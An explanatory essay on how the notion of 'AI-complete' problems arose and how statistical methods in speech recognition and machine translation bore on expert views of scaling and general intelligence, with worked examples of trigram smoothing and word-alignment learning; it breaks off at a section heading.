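# How Solving "AI-Complete" Problems Changed Expert Views on Scaling and General Intelligence

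## What "AI-complete" meant and what was at stake

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) call a task AI-complete when they think only a machine with general, human-level intelligence could do it. General intelligence means the ability to do well across most cognitive tasks, including new ones. From the 1980s on, researchers applied the label to understanding language, vision, translation and common sense. A program can play chess well without knowledge of anything else, but to translate novels well it would, on this view, need most of what a human translator knows about people and the world.

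Machines have since largely mastered four tasks that many experts expected to need general intelligence or a specially designed system: speech recognition, translation, the board game Go and commonsense question answering. The decisive ingredient was statistical learning, which means fitting a model's adjustable numbers (its parameters) to data instead of writing rules or facts by hand. How much this success challenged those experts' views depends on what they had meant by "AI-complete", a term people used in different ways.

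### Where the term came from

Fanya Montalvo is usually credited with coining "AI-complete". According to Wikipedia's *Fanya Montalvo*, she is a computer scientist who received a doctorate from the University of Massachusetts Amherst in 1976 and later worked at HP, MIT and Digital Equipment Corporation. The evidence that she coined the term is thin. Yampolskiy's *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012) dates the coinage only to "the 1980s" and cites no better source than Wikipedia.

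In his 1987 doctoral thesis, Erik Mueller called daydreaming one more AI-complete problem, and explained that anyone who could solve one problem in AI could solve all the others. He had built a program called DAYDREAMER, which *Towards a computational theory of human daydreaming* (Mueller and Dyer, 1985) presented as a model of how people rehearse plans and learn from failures by imagining scenes.

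A year later Mallery (1988), in *Thinking About Foreign Policy*, applied the term to language. Mallery was a political scientist at MIT asking whether AI could help diplomats, and he remarked in a footnote that a full solution to natural language processing requires a full solution to AI. Before then, he expected a series of increasingly sophisticated language programs, with people rewording texts into a form the programs could handle, and less rewording needed each time. He therefore expected steady progress on an AI-complete task and would have been surprised only if it were completed.

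By 1991 the term was in the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang. The entry, which Yampolskiy reproduces, applies it to problems whose solution "presupposes" human-level machine intelligence and which are, in other words, "just too hard". Its examples are a system that can see as well as a human and one that can understand and speak a language as well as a human. All attempts up to 1991 had "foundered on the amount of context information and 'intelligence'" these abilities seemed to require, although both may look modular (separable from the rest of intelligence). Later editors kept this sentence but changed the year to 1993 in one copy of *AI-complete*, 1996 on Cool Jargon of the Day and 2003 in a later version of *AI-complete*.

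Stuart Shapiro's *Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence* (1992) brought the idea into the scholarly literature. Yampolskiy quotes Shapiro's reasons for calling four areas AI-complete: natural language, problem solving, knowledge representation and reasoning, and vision. Shapiro argued that understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge, so a complete language system would also be a complete intelligent system. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had made a related point about translation long before the term existed. The argument has a gap, because a system might have encyclopedic knowledge but be unable to use it for anything except language. Shapiro was more guarded about vision, which qualifies "if we take 'interpreting' broadly enough". That condition matters because almost any task is AI-complete if defined broadly enough, but not if defined narrowly.

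### What the analogy with NP-completeness lacks

The term "AI-complete" is modeled on "NP-complete", which has an exact meaning in the theory of computation. A problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For example, suppose a host has a list of which guests know each other and wants to find fifty who are all acquainted. Checking a proposed group of fifty is easy, but finding one may require searching through an astronomical number of combinations.

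A reduction is a fast procedure that turns every instance of one problem into an instance of another, so that answering the new instance also answers the old one. If the host instead wants fifty guests who are all strangers, the host can swap every "knows" on the list for "does not know" and run a program for the original problem on the result. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP reduces to it. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for all of them. Richard Karp's 1972 paper proved that 21 problems are NP-complete, and Yampolskiy took it as his model.

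The early users of "AI-complete" did not define the class of AI problems, prove that any problem was complete for it, or offer reductions between tasks. They argued from how much a person seems to need to know to do the task. In his report, Mallery devotes several pages to a proof by Chapman (1985) about the computational difficulty of planning for several goals at once, a problem Chapman had defined exactly, but he makes the claim about language in one sentence of a footnote, without proof.

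The analogy also obscures a difference between Mueller's gloss and the Jargon File's. Under Mueller's, people could use a solver for one task to solve the rest. Cognitive Medium's *What if we had oracles for common machine learning problems?* similarly describes a search for problems whose solution would make an intelligent machine possible "as a byproduct". Under the Jargon File's, nobody can build the solver without first building a general intelligence.

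A perfect translation program shows how far apart these two readings are. If asked in Turkish how to plan a journey, it would return the same question in English. Nobody has shown how to convert journey-planning into translation, so on Mueller's reading translation has no good claim to being AI-complete. It might still qualify on the Jargon File's reading, because building a perfect translator might take everything a human mind has. That is a conjecture about every possible way of building one, and no reduction could prove it, but someone could disprove it by building a perfect translator that lacked some human mental abilities.

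Another mismatch is that NP-completeness concerns all instances of a problem, including the hardest, while an AI test samples only some instances of a task, usually not the hardest. Engineers routinely solve large practical instances of NP-complete problems without contradicting the theory. Similarly, a high average score on an AI test falls short of solving the task in the Jargon File's sense.

### Attempts at a formal definition

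Later researchers tried to supply the missing parts. The earliest attempt Yampolskiy reviews came from computer security. In 2003 Luis von Ahn and colleagues wanted puzzles that people can solve and programs cannot, the CAPTCHAs that guard websites. They defined an AI problem as a set of instances, a probability distribution over them and a function giving the right answers, where some fraction of people must answer correctly more often than a set threshold. The problem counts as hard if no current program reaches the threshold within a set running time and the AI community agrees that such a program is hard to find. Yampolskiy comments that this makes hardness a matter of democratic consensus. Hardness is also temporary under this definition, which has no bearing on general intelligence because a problem stops being hard once any kind of program solves it.

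Theorists often extend the Turing machine, the standard model of a computer, with an "oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions of some type in a single step. *Towards a theory of AI completeness* (Shahaf and Amir, 2007) makes the oracle a human. In the simplest version, the human answers certain yes-or-no questions instantly. In refinements that Yampolskiy describes, the human takes time, is right only with some probability, or performs better for a reward. Researchers can then classify a problem by how much of the work the human does and how much the machine does. According to a University of Illinois description of his project, Amir took it up because AI research had split intelligence into pieces and tried to solve them in isolation, and so missed a core they had in common.

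The two did give a reduction, in which text-to-speech software turns any problem of understanding written language into one of understanding speech. But their model takes the human's abilities as given and measures how much a person contributes to a task. It does not show whether a narrow program could make the same contribution.

Yampolskiy's definition stays closest to the original analogy. He imagines a "human oracle", a function that takes a string of text or data and returns whatever the union of all human minds could return. He also allows a version that returns the average human answer, which sets a far lower bar. An AI problem is any problem this oracle can solve. An AI problem is AI-complete if every other AI problem can be converted into it in polynomial time.

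Yampolskiy's first AI-complete problem is the Turing test, in which a machine must answer a questioner as a human would. To prove it complete, he poses the input of any problem the oracle can solve as a question and expects the output as the reply. He then reduces the Turing test to question answering, and question answering to speech understanding by reading the questions aloud. So the frequent complaint that nobody gave reductions between AI tasks is true of the 1980s and early 1990s but not of the later work.

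The reductions work, however, only because the tasks are broad enough to include every question a person could answer. The proof fails for slightly narrower tasks. Yampolskiy himself says that question answering is AI-complete only if questions can draw on earlier ones. He thought stand-alone questions were already within reach of Watson, the IBM program that beat champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. His speech result requires a system that answers what it hears. Speech recognition usually means only writing down the words, which would not help in a Turing test.

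He excludes chess because a starting position on a standard board can encode only limited information. The same reasoning excludes Go, where a full description of the board takes about as much storage as a line of text. He lists machine translation and commonsense knowledge only as likely candidates, without proof, and his source for translation is again Wikipedia. None of the four tasks has been proven AI-complete in the form that machines later mastered.

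### Scaling, inductive bias and special architecture

These definitions cover only what a system can do, but much of the argument about the four tasks was about how engineers should build one.

Special architecture means structure that designers build into a system based on a theory of the mind or of the subject, such as a grammar, a logic, a knowledge base, or separate modules for reasoning. It does not include general-purpose network designs. The main example of these is the transformer, the neural network design behind current language models, which engineers use for text, images and sound with modest changes.

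Inductive bias is a broader notion that covers all the assumptions built into a learning system that make it favour some solutions before it sees any data. A program that can fit only straight lines will draw one through any set of points, while a program that allows curves may draw something quite different. A learner with no inductive bias would have no reason to prefer one guess over another about a case it had not seen. Transformers have inductive biases too, so the dispute is about how much bias a system needs and whether it has to come from a theory of the task.

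Scaling means improving a system by adding computation, data and parameters while keeping its method largely the same. Engineers can also scale systems with special architectures, and Mallery wanted both scale and special architecture. The expert systems of his day had between 300 and 15,000 hand-written rules, took about two years to build at moderate size, and failed abruptly outside their range. He thought that getting beyond them required architectures that ground concepts in a record of particular experiences, so that a machine could learn by generalization and analogy. He also thought that no computer of the time came near the raw power of a brain. The open question is whether scale is enough when the learning method is simple.

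It is easy to confuse the belief that a machine needs special architecture for a single task, such as translating well, with the belief that it needs special architecture to be generally intelligent. Calling translation AI-complete links the two beliefs, because it means that good translation requires general intelligence. If general intelligence requires special architecture, then good translation does too. When a learning system without special architecture translates well, at least one of these premises must be false, but the success alone does not show which. Translation may not require general intelligence, or general intelligence may not require special architecture.

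Many people held the belief about the task on other grounds. A linguist with no view on general intelligence might have expected translation programs to need a grammar simply because languages have grammars. That linguist was wrong about translation but has nothing else to revise. Someone could also consistently think that plain learning will master one task after another, but that a single machine able to handle whatever comes up will still need a design of its own.

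### Three replies to a solved task

Someone who called a task AI-complete, and then sees a machine do it, has three replies available.

*It was never AI-complete.* On this view, the label was a mistake, and the task could be separated from the rest of intelligence. This reply requires no change in beliefs about general intelligence, but it is easy to make after the event. Yampolskiy's explanation of why chess does not qualify is reasonable, but he gave it in 2012, when chess programs could already beat every human player. The reply carries more weight from people who said in advance which tasks were AI-complete and which were not. Otherwise it is hard to distinguish from the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it.

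*It has not really been solved.* On this view, the machine passed only a surrogate task, a narrow stand-in for a broad ability that is hard to measure. The Winograd Schema Challenge, for example, uses pronoun puzzles to test common sense. Claims of human parity invite this reply because they mean only that a system scored as well as people on a stated test under stated conditions, while the Jargon File's standard was doing the whole task as well as a human. Unlike a change of label, this reply can be checked, because if it is right, there should be ordinary instances of the task on which the machine fails and people do not. If broader tests stop turning up such instances, the reply no longer holds.

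*The system that solved it has some generality.* This reply accepts the original claim, and we can test it by looking at what else the system can do. A model that translates, answers questions and writes programs supports it better than a program that only translates. The word "some" is needed because the formal definitions treat completeness as all or nothing, while real systems are general to different degrees. This is also the only reply that bears directly on architecture. If a system with no special architecture has some generality, that much generality did not require one.

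People can combine these replies or move between them, and the same success can support more than one, as programming shows. Yampolskiy classed programming as AI-hard, meaning at least as hard as the AI-complete problems, and wrote that no program could do it outside strictly restricted domains. Language models now write working programs from plain descriptions, including many that would take a skilled person a day or more. A sceptic can answer that everyday programming was never the hard part, since Yampolskiy's proof depends on the peculiar assignment of writing a program that replies to a remark as an average human would. Another sceptic can answer that models still miss the unstated requirements of large projects. A third person can note that the models that write code also translate and hold conversations, and conclude that Yampolskiy was right that programming requires general ability.

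## Speech recognition

Yampolskiy's proof does not cover speech recognition in the usual sense of transcribing speech. Decades earlier, an influential engineer had argued that even transcription requires something close to human intelligence.

### Pierce's letter

John R. Pierce was a senior research executive at Bell Laboratories who had supervised the team that developed the transistor. In 1969 he published a two-page letter, "Whither Speech Recognition?", in an acoustics journal. Liberman (2010) quotes much of it in *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of the IBM researcher who later led the field in the opposite direction.

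Pierce's main scientific argument was that people actually hear very little of what others say and supply much of it from memory, according to *Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015), a retrospective that borrows his title. On a noisy train, a native English speaker can follow a conversation that a foreigner fluent in English cannot, although the same sounds reach both. Pierce concluded that a "general phonetic typewriter", a machine that types whatever anyone says to it, was "simply impossible" unless the machine matched a native speaker in intelligence and knowledge of language. This is the Jargon File's idea of AI-completeness, a term it recorded about two decades later.

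In the rest of the letter, Pierce attacked the researchers, comparing them to "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers" who built elaborate systems, watched them fail for obscure reasons and learned nothing. *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (Church, 2011) picks out two of his objections that later researchers rarely answered. One was that success rates meant little, because a recogniser that got 95% of words right under easy conditions did far worse when the conditions changed. The other was that matching patterns is a kind of "artful deception", which tends to produce results sooner than science does but explains nothing. Pierce's example was ELIZA, a 1960s program that seemed to hold a conversation but did not understand what anyone typed.

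Bell Labs stopped its speech recognition research and, according to Furui, resumed it only several years later, under a visiting researcher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Liberman describes the effect on the whole country as devastating. He says that for about a decade after 1972, most American companies and universities either left the field or worked on systems that recognised a few words, spoken one at a time by a single person. But two years after Pierce's letter, DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, started the largest speech project yet.

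### The DARPA programme

DARPA's five-year programme aimed at speech understanding. Most researchers of the time agreed with Pierce that the sound alone did not carry enough information, and they planned to add the missing information by programming in knowledge of grammar, meaning and the subject under discussion. Pierce thought supplying the rest would take a native speaker's mind, but the programme's planners hoped a little knowledge would be enough if the subject was narrow.

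*The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, lists the targets that a study committee set in 1971. By 1976, a system was to accept connected speech, without pauses between words, from many cooperative speakers in a quiet room. It was to handle a 1,000-word vocabulary and a highly artificial grammar, and misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences. The committee gave this a "moderate chance of success".

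Carnegie Mellon University built two of the systems. They are useful to compare because they had the same task of answering spoken requests about a collection of documents, using a vocabulary of 1,011 words.

Hearsay-II was a set of independent programs called knowledge sources. One divided the sound into segments, another proposed words, and others checked grammar or predicted which word might come next. They communicated through a shared database, the "blackboard", where each could post a guess with a credibility rating or revise a guess that another had posted. If the sound left it unclear whether someone had said "tell" or "till", and "brings" or "rings", the word-level programs would post all four words, and the phrase-level programs would look for combinations that made a sentence the grammar allowed. A scheduler decided which guess to pursue next, starting with the most promising.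 In one experiment, this scheduling reduced Hearsay-II's error rate from 48% to 29%.

Harpy used a single network instead of a group of cooperating programs. Before anyone spoke, a compiler built it from the grammar by mapping all the permitted word sequences, then replacing each word with a smaller network of its possible pronunciations. The result had 15,000 nodes and took 13 hours to compile. Each path through it was one way of saying a permitted sentence. To recognise speech, Harpy worked through the sound from start to finish, scoring each path that might fit. At every step it dropped the paths whose scores fell too far below the best, a technique known as beam search. It typically examined only about 3% of the nodes.

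Harpy was the only system that clearly met DARPA's targets. It misinterpreted 5% of its test sentences, compared with 9% for Hearsay-II, and used about a third as much computation. The difference in accuracy is weak evidence by itself, since Hearsay-II's 9% was two sentences out of 22, all spoken by one man. The two other systems in the final comparison misinterpreted 56% and 76% of sentences, but their grammars allowed three to six times as many words at each point, which made their tasks harder.

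Erman and colleagues, who had built Hearsay-II, attributed Harpy's success partly to its speed, which let it keep considering unlikely paths, so it seldom discarded the right one early. They also credited its better rules for how sounds change where words meet, and said its builders had spent more time debugging it. They doubted that the design would extend to richer language, because its network would grow very large and could not hold some kinds of knowledge.

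The result is evidence against elaborate machinery for reasoning about speech, but less so against linguistic knowledge, because people had written Harpy's grammar and pronunciation rules by hand. Harpy also drew on statistical work. According to *The Harpy speech recognition system*, its design followed a comparison of an earlier Hearsay with Dragon, a Carnegie Mellon system that represented speech as a network of states with probabilities for moving between them. Harpy kept the network but dropped the probabilities. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, ranks Dragon as clearly the programme's best recogniser and Harpy as second. However, Dragon was not in the final 1976 comparison, and Jelinek was not a neutral judge, because he had hired the couple who built it.

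### IBM's statistical method

Frederick Jelinek, an information theorist, took over IBM's new speech group in 1972. By his account, IBM had entered the field because it worried that computers would soon be fast enough for every existing purpose, and it expected speech recognition to use a lot of computing power. The group wanted to transcribe speech with few restrictions on subject or grammar. Erman and colleagues noted that people called this "speech recognition" to distinguish it from DARPA's "speech understanding".

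Jelinek's group treated speech as a message sent over a noisy channel, a standard problem in information theory. The speaker has a string of words W in mind. Speaking turns the words into a sound A, with all the variation that voices and rooms introduce. The recogniser hears only A and must find the words that most probably lay behind it:

Ŵ = the W that maximises P(W | A) = the W that maximises P(A | W) × P(W)

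Here P(W | A) is the probability of the words given the sound. By Bayes' theorem, this equals P(A | W) × P(W) divided by P(A). The sound is the same for every candidate, so P(A) doesn't affect which candidate is most probable, and the recogniser can ignore it. Engineers can estimate the two remaining quantities separately, from different data. The acoustic model, P(A | W), gives the probability that someone saying W would produce this sound. The language model, P(W), gives the probability that someone would say W at all.

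For the acoustic model, the group first reduced the sound to a string of symbols, one for every hundredth of a second, from an alphabet of 200. It then represented each word by a *hidden Markov model*, an imaginary machine that moves through a series of states, roughly one or more for each sound in the word. At each step the machine emits a symbol and either stays in its current state or moves to another, both at random, with fixed probabilities learned from recorded speech. It can stay in a state for several steps, which allows for a drawn-out vowel. The states are hidden because an observer sees only the symbols. Given a new string of symbols, the recogniser can calculate the probability that the machine for "cream" would have produced it, and it can do the same for a sentence by joining the machines for single words.

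Jelinek's group had more trouble with the language model. They thought it should involve English grammar, and a linguist in the group promised to "just make a little grammar", but never did. Instead the group counted three-word sequences, or trigrams, in a large body of text. If "she wants" appears 1,000 times and "she wants ice" twice, the estimated probability of "ice" after "she wants" is 0.002. The probability of a sentence is the product of such estimates, each of which depends only on the previous two words. Models based on sequences of any fixed length n are called n-gram models.

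Many valid word sequences never occur in the text, and a count of zero would prevent the recogniser from getting them right. The group therefore used smoothing, which blended three estimates: how often the word follows the previous two words, how often it follows the previous one, and how often it occurs at all. The group calculated the weights, which add up to 1.

Finally, the recogniser has to search the possible strings of words without scoring each one, because a vocabulary of 5,000 words allows about 10^37 strings of ten words. IBM used a version of the Viterbi algorithm, which works through the sound from start to finish and keeps only the best route into each state, much as Harpy kept its best paths.

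### A worked example

Suppose someone says "She wants ice cream" with a slight slur, and the recogniser has to choose between "ice cream" and "I scream". Because of the slur, the acoustic model gives the sound a probability of 0.006 under "I scream" and only 0.004 under "ice cream" (the numbers are invented).

The language model gives "ice" a probability of 0.002 after "she wants" and "cream" a probability of 0.3 after "wants ice", so the probability of "ice cream" after "she wants" is 0.002 × 0.3, or 0.0006. For the rival phrase, "I" has a probability of 0.0001 after "she wants". The text never contains "wants I scream", so the model uses smoothing to estimate the probability of "scream". It takes a weighted average of how often "scream" follows "wants I", how often it follows "I", and how often it appears overall. If "scream" follows "I" once in a thousand times and makes up one in 100,000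 of all words, and the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the estimate is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.00001, or about 0.0003. The probability of "I scream" after "she wants" is then 0.0001 × 0.0003, or 0.00000003.

| Phrase | P(A given W) | P(W) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| ice cream | 0.004 | 0.0006 | 0.0000024 |
| I scream | 0.006 | 0.00000003 | 0.00000000018 |

The program scores "ice cream" more than 10,000 times as high as "I scream", despite the slurred pronunciation. If the speaker had said "When I see a spider, I scream", the trigrams after "a spider" would have favoured "I scream". The program gets both sentences right with no information about what ice cream is or why anyone would fear a spider. It would do worse if the only word that distinguished the two phrases came ten words earlier, because a trigram model predicts each word from just the two before it.

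### Did the method avoid special architecture?

It replaced hand-written grammar and meaning with counts, but people who knew about speech still built structure into it. A pronunciation dictionary listed the sounds in each word. Later versions had a separate model for each sound in the context of its neighbours. With about 50 basic sounds, this would have required 125,000 models, too many to train, so the group used a program to sort similar contexts into classes. The system also had a strong inductive bias, the assumption that each word depends only on the previous two. This is false of English, but it worked because nearby words carry much of the information.

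Around 1978 the group gave up artificial grammars and set out to recognise sentences from IBM's internal correspondence. It named the new system Tangora, after a champion typist. The system had a vocabulary of 5,000 words and by 1984 ran in close to real time, as the group had promised IBM's managers. Each speaker had to train it to their own voice and pause between words, so it was still far from Pierce's general typewriter.

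The group's better answer to Pierce's complaint that speech research produced no knowledge was to compare methods on the same recordings, using a score calculated by computer. Liberman credits this practice with turning what Pierce had called "experience" into experiment. DARPA adopted it in 1986 for a new speech programme, partly to reassure sceptics. Some researchers complained that the constant testing made them feel they were back in kindergarten, but it allowed many small improvements to accumulate over decades.

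### How linguists and AI researchers received it

One reason linguists distrusted word counts came from Noam Chomsky's *Syntactic Structures* (1957). Chomsky observed that neither "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" nor the same words in reverse order had probably ever occurred in English. He concluded that a statistical model would rule out both as equally remote, although only the first is grammatical. Liberman notes that later work showed this is not true of every statistical model. A possible reason is smoothing, which gives unseen sentences different probabilities depending on their parts. Chomsky's point that no model with a fixed window can capture every dependency between distant words has held up better. Church, who had built statistical systems, accepted this in 2011 but reported that attempts to handle the unusual long-distance cases tended to break more sentences than they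 fixed.

In the late 1970s, Church was writing a dissertation at MIT on speech recognition, using a grammar without probabilities. When Liberman suggested adding some, Church joked that this would work but would be wrong, and quoted one of his professors: "If you need to count higher than one, you've made a mistake." By the 1980s, he was a leading advocate of statistical methods.

In *Where's the AI?* (1991), the AI researcher Roger Schank recalls meeting a colleague at Yale in 1974 whose program recognised the spoken numbers one to ten by comparing each sound with stored examples. Schank decided that this was not AI, because it would not scale up to every word in the language. He thought a real solution needed a theory of how people use their understanding of a situation to predict what they will hear. By 1991 he still wanted such a theory, but admitted that one could now conceive of a program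 that stored all the words of English and compared sounds with them. He had changed his mind about what scale could do for speech recognition without giving up his view of intelligence.

Others changed their views less. Five years after Tangora met its deadline, a Bell Labs abstract, *Implications of an Early Experiment in Speech Understanding* (1989), described transcription as "arguably impossible" without some ability to understand the message. Price (1994) found that the two camps were suspicious of each other, if they knew of each other's work at all, and that linguists and psychologists tended to see the automatic methods as a collection of tricks for limited domains.

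Jelinek is remembered for saying in 1988 that his system improved whenever he fired a linguist. His group's work was less hostile to grammar than the joke suggests, and he later titled an article *Some of my Best Friends are Linguists* (2005). Members of the group were "sure" that a grammatical language model would beat trigrams, and in 1987 they paid for a large collection of sentences marked with their grammatical structure, so that a program could learn grammar from them. They had also hoped to improve prediction by using the parts of speech of earlier words, but this did not help. Trigrams survived partly because the people who most wanted to replace them with something more linguistic tried and found little gain.

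### Neural networks and human parity

In the early 2010s, engineers began using neural networks for much of the acoustic model's work. They trained a network with many layers to identify which state a stretch of sound came from, replacing the fairly simple statistical distribution they had fitted to the sounds of each state. At first they kept the hidden Markov models and the language model. Later, they trained a single network to convert sound to text, which removed most of the remaining hand-built parts, including the pronunciation dictionary.

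In 2016 researchers at Microsoft claimed human parity on Switchboard, a standard test of recorded telephone conversations in American English. They measured word error rate, which is the number of words a transcript gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. The system's rate was just below that of professional transcribers. IBM measured human transcribers again and in 2017 reported an error rate below the system's. The dispute was over how carefully the transcribers had worked, and the gap was narrow enough for a second listening to reverse the result.

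Parity on Switchboard also did not show that systems could handle Pierce's hardest cases. Each speaker in those calls has a separate recording channel, so the test does not include people talking over one another in a meeting. It also does not cover the range of accents and background noise that a general speech-driven typewriter would have to handle. Pierce had complained in 1969 that accuracy collapsed when conditions changed, and an average over one set of recordings does not show whether that was still true.

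### Which reply the experts gave

Pierce was right that listeners guess, and that a machine would have to guess too. *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise*, a post on the blog Language Log, compares language models with different levels of uncertainty in predicting the next word. The recogniser's errors increased in a regular way as that uncertainty rose. But Pierce wrongly assumed that good guesses require a native speaker's intelligence. Counts of word sequences supplied enough good guesses to make recognition useful.

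This supports the reply that transcription was never AI-complete. Jelinek's group bet on that in the 1970s, when it set out to transcribe speech without a system for understanding it. Church similarly describes the later revival of statistical work as a deliberate retreat from AI-complete problems to simpler ones that researchers could solve.

Many people, including some of the winners, also replied that machines had not really solved the task. Jelinek wrote in 2009 that speech recognition "remains unsolved to this day", while Liberman called it "quite workable in many applications" a year later. These statements are compatible because Jelinek meant the whole task and Liberman meant products. Even so, Moore and Marxer (2016), in *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, found that speech researchers had grown more confident that some of the survey scenarios would eventually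 come true.

Hardly anyone in this history treated a better recogniser as a step towards general intelligence, and accurate transcription alone is no evidence of generality. Jelinek presented his methods as engineering, and Liberman thought their wider value was in giving scientists new tools for studying language. After more than fifty years in the field, Roger Moore called a 2025 talk *From Talking and Listening Devices to Intelligent Communicative Machines*, a title that distinguishes listening from intelligence.

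## Machine translation

Nine years before Pierce wrote that typing out speech takes a native speaker's mind, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel made a similar claim about translation and argued for it more carefully. He was a philosopher and logician at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In 1952, by his own account, he was probably the only person in the world who spent more than half his working time on machine translation. By the end of 1958, the field had the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time researchers, and he had visited most of the American groups to see what they had achieved.

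Bar-Hillel (1960) surveyed machine translation research in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* and attacked a goal that many researchers shared: fully automatic, high-quality translation. This meant translation that nobody corrected and that met the standard of an average qualified translator, who, he noted, also makes mistakes.

### "The box was in the pen"

Bar-Hillel put his main argument in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). A boy called John has been looking for his toy box and at last finds it. "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, and a translator into French has to choose between *stylo* and *parc*. The argument runs:

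1. To match a qualified translator, a machine must choose the right meaning of "pen".
2. The words of the passage do not settle the choice. Readers settle it because they know roughly how big toy boxes, writing pens and playpens are.
3. A computer does not have this knowledge, and nobody can supply all the knowledge of this kind that it would need.
4. Sentences like this one will turn up sometimes, even if rarely.
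5. A machine working alone will therefore fall short of a qualified translator.

The third step is the most doubtful. Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually asked why they could not give the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that it would then need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them. A machine would have to make the same inferences in the same circumstances, and Bar-Hillel knew of no serious proposal for getting one to do so.

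Bar-Hillel concluded that no "existing or imaginable program" could work out what "pen" means in "The box was in the pen". Nobody had proposed a way to do this in 1960, but that supports only a weaker conclusion. He also left room for an exception, writing elsewhere in the survey that machines unable to learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word", would never consistently translate well. He did not say what he expected of machines that could learn.

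Bar-Hillel admitted that he did not know how common such sentences were, and that a whole scientific article might not contain one. But he warned against what others had called the "80% fallacy", the belief that once a method does 80% of a job, finishing it will take only a quarter as much effort again. A Russian sentence of twenty words might have tens of thousands of possible English renderings. A program that settles all but four words, and leaves three options for each of those, reduces the total to about eighty. The work then looks almost done, even though those four words remain because they are the hardest. He expected the last few percent of cases to defeat "every conceivable effort".

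He also opposed letting a program choose the most frequent translation of an ambiguous word. The result would read smoothly, so readers would have few clues that something was wrong, and some might act on a mistranslation. He preferred to have the machine list the options and a human editor choose between them.

### Weaver on context

Bar-Hillel was arguing against an idea that had helped start the field. In July 1949 the mathematician Warren Weaver sent a memorandum on translation to about 200 acquaintances. Weaver reasoned that someone who sees a single word through a hole in a card may be unable to tell what it means, but that the meaning becomes clear if the hole is widened to show N words on either side, for a large enough N. The practical problem was to find the smallest N that works in a tolerable share of cases.

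Bar-Hillel accepted that enough context resolves ambiguity for intelligent readers, but thought Weaver had wrongly extended this claim to computers. A computer could process the whole paragraph about John, or a whole book, and still lack the knowledge that a toy box is too big to fit in a writing pen. Without that knowledge, the extra context would not help it choose the right meaning of "pen."

### From ALPAC to 1971

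In 1966 ALPAC, a committee advising the US government, reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. American funding fell sharply. The AI researcher Yorick Wilks later pointed out that the report was about costs, though people often remember it as a scientific verdict.

Specialists continued to disagree. *Feasibility Study on Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Lehmann and Stachowitz, 1971) gathered the opinions of about twenty experts for the US Air Force. Bar-Hillel judged the output of a Russian–English system then in use to be 35 to 40% of the way to completeness, and thought five more years of linguistic work might add 15 percentage points. Michael Zarechnak, who ran the system, put it at about 80%. One participant explained that Bar-Hillel was judging how readable the output was, while Zarechnak was judging how informative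 it was. Paul Garvin, another veteran of the field, expected acceptable translations in five to ten years if someone paid for the work. Three Soviet researchers, who rejected ALPAC's conclusion outright, expected a high-quality system in about five years.

Optimists and pessimists agreed that hardware was no longer an important obstacle, and they thought the remaining problem was to describe language well enough. But the methods that eventually worked needed far more computing power than anyone had in 1971, and much less linguistic description than they expected.

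### How IBM's program learned which words match

In 1987 Jelinek's group at IBM began applying its speech recognition method to translation. The group used the same noisy-channel formula, with a French sentence in place of the sound and an English original in place of the speaker's words. It kept the language model and replaced the acoustic model with a translation model, which gave the probability of the French sentence given a particular English one.

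The group trained it on the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which appear in both English and French. Nobody had marked which words corresponded, and Jelinek recalls that no one in the group spoke French at the start. The program had to find the correspondences from which words tended to appear in matching sentences.

Suppose the collection contains only two pairs, "the house" with "la maison" and "the flower" with "la fleur". At first the program has no information about what any word means, so for each English word it gives each of the three French words a probability of one third. It then repeats two steps.

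The program divides each French word among the words in the matching English sentence, in proportion to the current probabilities. In the first round, "the" and "house" each get half of "la" and half of "maison".

This step recalculates the probabilities. Over both pairs, "the" has two halves of "la", half of "maison" and half of "fleur", or two words in total. The probability that "the" becomes "la" therefore rises to 1/2, and the probability of "maison" falls to 1/4. "House" has half of "la" and half of "maison", so each gets a probability of 1/2.

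In the second round, "the" has a weaker claim to "maison" (1/4) than "house" does (1/2), so "house" gets two thirds of it. As the rounds continue, the probabilities move towards the right answer:

| Translation | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the → la | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 1 |
| the → maison | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0 |
| house → la | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0 |
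| house → maison | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 1 |

"La" occurs in both pairs, so "the" accounts for it better than "house" does, which leaves "maison" as the match for "house". The same procedure, called expectation-maximisation, works on millions of sentences. IBM's more complex models also let one English word produce several French words or none, and learned how word order changes between the two languages.

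A system of this kind, translating into French, might well have got Bar-Hillel's sentence right. The French for "in the pen" is "dans le parc" if the pen is a playpen, and this phrase is far more common than "dans le stylo" (in the writing pen) because *parc* also means "park". But the same counts could also lead the system to choose "dans le parc" when the sentence was about ink in a writing pen. Bar-Hillel had anticipated this kind of error. He pointed out that a rule associating pens with inkstands would correctly translate "The pen was in the inkstand" but mistranslate "The inkstand was in the pen".

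### Stone soup

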